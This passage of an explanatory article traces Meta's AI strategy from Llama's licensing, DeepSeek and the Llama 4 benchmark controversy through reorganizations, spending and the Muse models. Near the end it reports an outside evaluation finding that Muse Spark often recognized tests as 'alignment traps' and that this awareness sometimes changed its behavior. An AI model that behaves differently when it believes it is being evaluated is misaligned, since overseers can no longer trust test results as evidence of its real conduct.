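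Meta was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little by itself, since a paper about a chatbot's possible military uses doesn't show that an army relies on one. But the same researchers could have downloaded a newer Llama model, and Meta's rules would have done no more to stop them.

Three days later Meta made an exception to the ban for the United States. Until then, the ban had mostly restrained America's own contractors, because they respect American licences. The Times reported, in a story the Deccan Herald carried, that American agencies and contractors working on national security could now use Llama, and that Meta was working with Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril. Meta also extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

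Clegg wrote that widespread use of American open models would benefit the United States' economy and security. The Times also gave a more self-interested reason. Two people with knowledge of the company said that its executives feared harsh regulation of open models, and that the Reuters report had made them more afraid. Working with the Pentagon was a good way to answer the charge that Llama helped Beijing.

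Meta's two positions that week are hard to reconcile. If a free chatbot is irrelevant to the Chinese military, it is not obvious why the American military needs one to keep its technological edge. Meta could say that it was dismissing an old model and offering new ones, but the new ones were available in China too. Clegg's better argument, which does not depend on military use of Llama, is that if the world is going to build on somebody's free models, the United States gains when they are American.

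An early military product gave no sign that Llama would change how wars are fought. Scale AI built a tool called Defense Llama and advertised it with a sample answer about which bombs to use on a concrete building. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later became Meta's chief AI officer. Munitions experts told The Intercept that the answer was wrong in places and too vague to use. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said anyone who suggested choosing weapons this way would be "laughed out of the room". Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and did not represent the real product, and later added a caption saying so. The experts were judging an advertisement, and the working tool may have been better.

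### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. On January 27, Fortune's *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Meta had set up four teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well so cheaply. Two days later, The New York Times (2025) published Metz and Isaac's article about Meta engineers who saw DeepSeek's success as vindication.

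Critics had called it reckless to give away powerful models, and many people had assumed that open models would always trail closed ones. R1 was evidence that LeCun was right about how quickly an open field could move, but not that Meta would lead it.

The tone had changed by June, when Isaac and Metz wrote that DeepSeek had released models in late 2024 that "were built upon Llama but were more advanced" and had taken fewer resources to create. They added that Meta's openness appeared to have given others an advantage. They did not attribute the statement about Llama to anyone.

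DeepSeek's own papers contradict this claim for the company's main models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek itself trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using a design it had developed for its previous model. V3 has 671 billion weights divided into groups called experts. For each token, the program scores the experts and uses only the most suitable ones, so it uses about 37 billion weights, or 5.5 percent of the total. Llama 3 used all of its weights for every token. Weights trained for one arrangement cannot simply be reused in another, and the report mentions Llama only as a competitor. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base version further.

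DeepSeek did use Llama to build some of the smaller models it released with R1. It fine-tuned existing open models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, which is a form of distillation. DeepSeek's download page lists six of these models, two based on Llama and four on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weights models.

| DeepSeek model | What it started from | Contains Llama's weights? |
|---|---|---|
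| V3 | DeepSeek's own training | No |
| R1 | V3's base version | No |
| Two smaller R1 models | Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| Four smaller R1 models | Qwen 2.5 | No |

DeepSeek made the two Llama versions by using what R1 had learned to improve Meta's model. These versions were less capable than R1 and came out in January 2025, so they cannot be the advanced models that Isaac and Metz dated to late 2024. The method also didn't depend on Llama. On a difficult American mathematics contest, the larger Llama version solved 70 percent of the problems, while a Qwen version less than half its size solved about 73 percent.

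A looser reading of "built upon" is easier to defend. DeepSeek acknowledged at the time that its first language model, from 2023, closely followed Llama's design, and its engineers could study everything Meta had published. Meta's openness probably helped DeepSeek get started. But that is a much smaller claim than the one in the June article, and it gives Llama a modest part in DeepSeek's success, whether that success is seen as vindicating Meta's openness or as showing that it helped a rival.

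Keeping a model closed would not have prevented this kind of help altogether. DeepSeek's researchers write in the R1 paper that V3 may have learned indirectly from models whose weights OpenAI had not released, because the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers those models had generated. They say they did not add such answers deliberately.

The help also went in the other direction, because DeepSeek published its methods and weights, and the engineers in Meta's war rooms could study both. By the summer of 2026, American companies trying to cut their AI bills were increasingly using Chinese open models, the Times reported in the article that the Oman Observer reprinted. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns about those models with regulators in Washington. A Google vice president had warned against Meta's approach in 2023, but Google was now among the companies backing open models.

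## Spending, reorganization and the retreat from Llama

Early in 2025, Zuckerberg boasted that Meta's next AI model would be a "beast". Isaac and Metz began their June 2025 article with Meta's AI conference that April, where the new Llama 4 did worse than rival models, the voice features Zuckerberg had wanted were not ready, and many developers left underwhelmed.

One technical reason, Isaac and Metz wrote, was that Meta had less experience than its rivals with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI and Google had meanwhile produced models that reason through a problem before answering. A year later Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave his own explanation in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026). A lab normally has some people improving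 its current model while others explore new methods for later ones. Bosworth said Meta had put all its future ideas into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline", so it started Llama 4 behind on reasoning and other important techniques.

The two explanations are compatible, because labs use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Bosworth's is more favorable to Meta, since he described Llama 4's failure as a side effect of Llama 3's success, but he also admitted that the company had not been focused enough.

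### The benchmark episode

Meta said its two new Llama models did as well as or better than comparable models from OpenAI and Google. Part of its evidence came from LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, where only the gap between two models matters. A model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

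Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models, had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it second on the site. The announcement said the rating was for an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis, but developers could not download it. When LMArena later tested the version they could download, it ranked about thirty places lower. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model.

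Meta had disclosed part of this, and entering a version that suits the test is different from stealing the answers. But a rating only helps developers if it describes the model they will get, and Meta's main selling point was that they could download its models. Platformer's *Meta's Llama drama* reported that Meta was also defending itself against allegations that it had trained Llama 4 specifically to do well on tests.

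Isaac and Metz describe the episode imprecisely. They write that Meta cited "its own testing benchmarks" and that nobody had briefed Zuckerberg on the "customized tests", but every company faced the same test on LMArena, and Meta had customized the model. Their account of Zuckerberg's reaction comes from two unnamed people, who said he was upset when he found out. This may well be true, but it also clears Zuckerberg, who had promoted the models in an Instagram video, and leaves the blame with a team whose leader he later demoted.

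### Hiring, and the talk of giving up on Llama

Zuckerberg responded by adding people to Meta's AI division. Isaac and Metz reported that it grew from a few hundred people in 2023 to more than 1,000 in 2025, and that the growth led to infighting. Some engineers burned out and left. Employees compared Zuckerberg's attention to the Eye of Sauron, the all-seeing villain of *The Lord of the Rings*.

Zuckerberg then looked for new leaders. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a minority stake in Scale AI, a start-up that works with AI training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, along with several of his executives. Isaac and Metz noted that Wang had many contacts in AI but no reputation for deep technical expertise. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, thought the choice might be unpopular with Meta's scientists, many of whom had already left.

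In June 2025, Meta approached more than 45 researchers at OpenAI, and at least four had accepted jobs by the time the article appeared. The reported $100 million offer, which became famous, was at the top of the range, and Isaac and Metz do not say whether the researcher accepted it or over how many years Meta would have paid it. Meta also discussed buying the search start-up Perplexity without reaching a deal, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, turned Zuckerberg down. Still, in a June 30 memo that Goldman obtained, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

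While Meta was hiring, some executives discussed "de-investing" in Llama and using closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead. Meta's spokesperson denied that its commitment to Llama had weakened and promised "multiple additional releases this year alone".

In July, Eli Tan reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the most powerful Llama model, and developing a closed one instead. Siegler quotes Tan's story in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*. Meta said that its position on open source was "unchanged" and that it would continue to train both open and closed models. Siegler called that spin. He also suspected that some insiders were leaking the discussions to stop Meta from abandoning openness, which is a good reason not to treat the reported discussions as a decision.

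Meta's later actions matched the discussions more closely than the denials. When Meta announced a new flagship in April 2026, it compared the model with "our previous model, Llama 4 Maverick". That wording leaves room for small or specialized Llama releases in between, but not for the new main model that most readers would have expected from the spokesperson's promise. The other half of the report also held up to some extent. Bosworth told Kantrowitz in July 2026 that Meta was renting models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its internal development, though it was also building its own.

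### The reorganizations

Meta set up a generative AI group under Al-Dahle in 2023 to add the technology to its products. Its older research lab, FAIR, remained separate until January 2024, when Zuckerberg announced that he was combining the two. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, saw this as an attempt both to build general-purpose chatbots faster and to attract researchers, many of whom wanted to work on more ambitious problems than tagging photos.

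In May 2025 Meta divided its AI work again. An AI products team took charge of the Meta AI assistant and features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a unit called AGI Foundations took charge of Llama. FAIR remained separate from both, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Meta hoped smaller teams would develop products faster, although speed had also been a reason for merging teams sixteen months earlier.

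Isaac and Metz wrote that Zuckerberg "sidelined" Al-Dahle that month. Meta's organization chart still listed him as co-lead of AGI Foundations, and Axios reported that no executives were leaving. These accounts can both be right, since he had gone from running the whole generative AI group to sharing control of one part of it.

The new structure lasted about a month. On June 30 Zuckerberg put the product teams, the Llama teams and FAIR into Meta Superintelligence Labs, along with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Friedman joined to lead products and applied research.

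In August Meta split that division into four groups, for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. Two people told the Times that the reorganization would probably be the last for some time, according to OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg Shakes Up Meta’s A.I. Efforts, Again*. They also said that Meta was considering shrinking the division, which by then had thousands of people. The June article gave a figure of just over 1,000, and the teams the division had absorbed since then may explain the difference.

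Wang's group, TBD Lab, worked behind glass panels next to Zuckerberg's office. In December 2025, Tan reported in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* that Zuckerberg wanted to keep the lab away from the company's bureaucracy. Tan also described an us-versus-them mentality between the recruits and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants.

By April 2026 another unit, under Maher Saba, was working alongside Wang's division and supplying what an internal memo called "the data engine" for improving Meta's models. Meta had therefore made a significant addition to the August structure in less than eight months. Fortune (2026) reported that many people saw the unit as a way for Zuckerberg to hedge his bet on Wang. In May, Tan, Huang and Isaac reported the 8,000 layoffs and the transfers to a new AI team. The sources' prediction looks better if it covered only the four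 groups, which Saba's unit did not replace, but "some time" is so vague that the prediction is hard to disprove.

### What Meta has spent

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, which at Meta are mostly data centers and the chips inside them. The figures below come from the annual results of Meta (2024), Meta (2025) and Meta (2026), and include payments on leased equipment.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | Forecast for the following year, given with these results |
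|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $28.10 billion | 21% | $30–37 billion |
| 2024 | $39.23 billion | 24% | $60–65 billion |
| 2025 | $72.22 billion | 36% | $115–135 billion |

In both 2024 and 2025, Meta spent more than the top of the range it had forecast early in the year. It seemed likely to do so again in 2026, because by October it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in all of 2023.

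Not all of this spending is for competing with OpenAI. Meta said in January 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which is showing people posts and advertisements. It did not repeat that statement a year later, when it attributed the growth in spending to both Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business.

On the other hand, capital expenditure leaves out some of the most publicized costs. The researchers' pay is an operating expense, and the Scale deal was an investment in another company. Meta spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies in 2025, up from $11 million the year before, and Scale probably accounts for most of it.

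Meta's profits reflect this spending slowly because the company pays for servers when it buys them but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. Meta lengthened that period to 5.5 years in January 2025. At that rate, $5.5 billion of servers reduces profit by $1 billion a year. The change cut Meta's expected depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion without saving any cash.

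The strain appears sooner in free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for equipment. It fell from $52.1 billion in 2024 to $43.6 billion in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative $2.1 billion. Meta's operating profit also fell that quarter, by 37 percent from a year earlier, because of a $10 billion legal settlement over teenagers' safety. Without that charge, Gerut reports, it would have been $22.9 billion, more than the year before. Meta has also borrowed, doubling its long-term debt to $58.7 billion during 2025.

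### Is the spending worth it?

In Isaac and Metz's June 2025 article, Matt Murphy, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, explained why companies like Meta spend so much. He said many chief executives expect AI to be the biggest thing in their lifetime and fear being left behind. "It is worth anything to prevent that," he said. This explains the behavior well, but shareholders can't use it to tell when Meta is paying too much. The article also cited some AI researchers who said Zuckerberg had not clearly explained what Meta's AI was for, apart from improving digital advertising.

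Bosworth made a more limited case to Kantrowitz. He said Meta can rent good models, but having a competitive one of its own limits "how much rent somebody can charge you". Kantrowitz pointed out that Apple was paying Google about a billion dollars to use Gemini. Meta's data centers do much more than replace a rented chatbot, because they also support apps that more than three billion people use every day. Even so, a stronger bargaining position would justify only a small part of spending $140 billion a year.

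The best argument for the spending is that Meta's main business is growing quickly. Revenue rose 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's results (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as saying, "Our investments are paying off." Shares rose more than 5 percent after hours. Euronews credited AI investments with the revenue growth in its headline, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026).

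That could be right, because better predictions of what people will click make advertisements more valuable. But advertising brought in almost 98 percent of Meta's revenue in 2025, when its newest flagship model was the disappointing Llama 4. The company's growth is therefore a better argument for spending on AI for advertising than for spending on superintelligence. Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote before the October results that investors still wanted clarity about how the spending would produce returns.

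### Muse Spark and the models since

In March 2026 Tan reported that Meta had postponed a model code-named Avocado from that month to at least May. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model had trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3.0, and Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini. A separate source gave Rajan, Nair and Paul of Reuters a similar account of the model's performance. Meta said only that people would see its work "very soon".

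Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, less than four weeks later. If this was Avocado, as seems likely, the reported delay was shorter than Tan's sources expected. But the sources seem to have been right about the model's weaknesses. Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out alone in its technical post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026).

Muse Spark was a closed model: people could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could connect their own software to it, but nobody outside Meta could download the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. In a second announcement that day, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it hoped to "open-source future versions". Less than two years earlier, Zuckerberg had called open source necessary for a good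 future with AI.

Meta said its researchers had rebuilt their methods in nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. To estimate this, they trained a series of small models, measured how performance improved with more computing power, and calculated how much they would need to reach a given level. This is a standard method and the gain may be real, but Maverick was a weak model to compare against.

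Keeping the model closed also helped Meta with safety. Meta said Muse Spark reliably refused requests about biological and chemical weapons because of filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in the system around the model. Meta could not have enforced the safety training or the guardrails on downloaded copies.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model the group had observed. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness changed the model's behavior in a small number of tests, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta decided that this was no reason to hold the model back, but the awareness makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of how the model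 will behave elsewhere.

In June, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark Meta's most credible model yet. Meta released an upgrade in July, and its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported major gains in coding, one of the weaknesses the company had admitted in April. Muse Glimmer, the small model with downloadable weights, came out in August.

Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called Meta's first frontier model, followed on October 12. *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims the best results on several tests of personal and professional tasks, memory and coding, but not an overall lead. It also addresses the suspicion that companies tune their models to do well on popular tests, which had badly hurt Meta with Llama 4. Meta compared scores on the kinds of tasks it had focused on late in training with scores on tasks it had not targeted. The more powerful version,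 Muse Wonder Full, did better on the untargeted tasks than the pattern for an earlier Muse Spark would predict. This is a sensible check, though Meta chose both sets of tasks.

Meta was also competing on price by then. In November it released Muse Ember, its smallest model, and said in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) that Ember matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. The scores came from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, but Ember's costs were estimates.

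Developers can connect their software to Muse Wonder through Meta's servers or use it in Muse Code, a coding tool with paying subscribers. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue. These products undermine that argument, because other companies could offer Muse Wonder for less if Meta released its weights.
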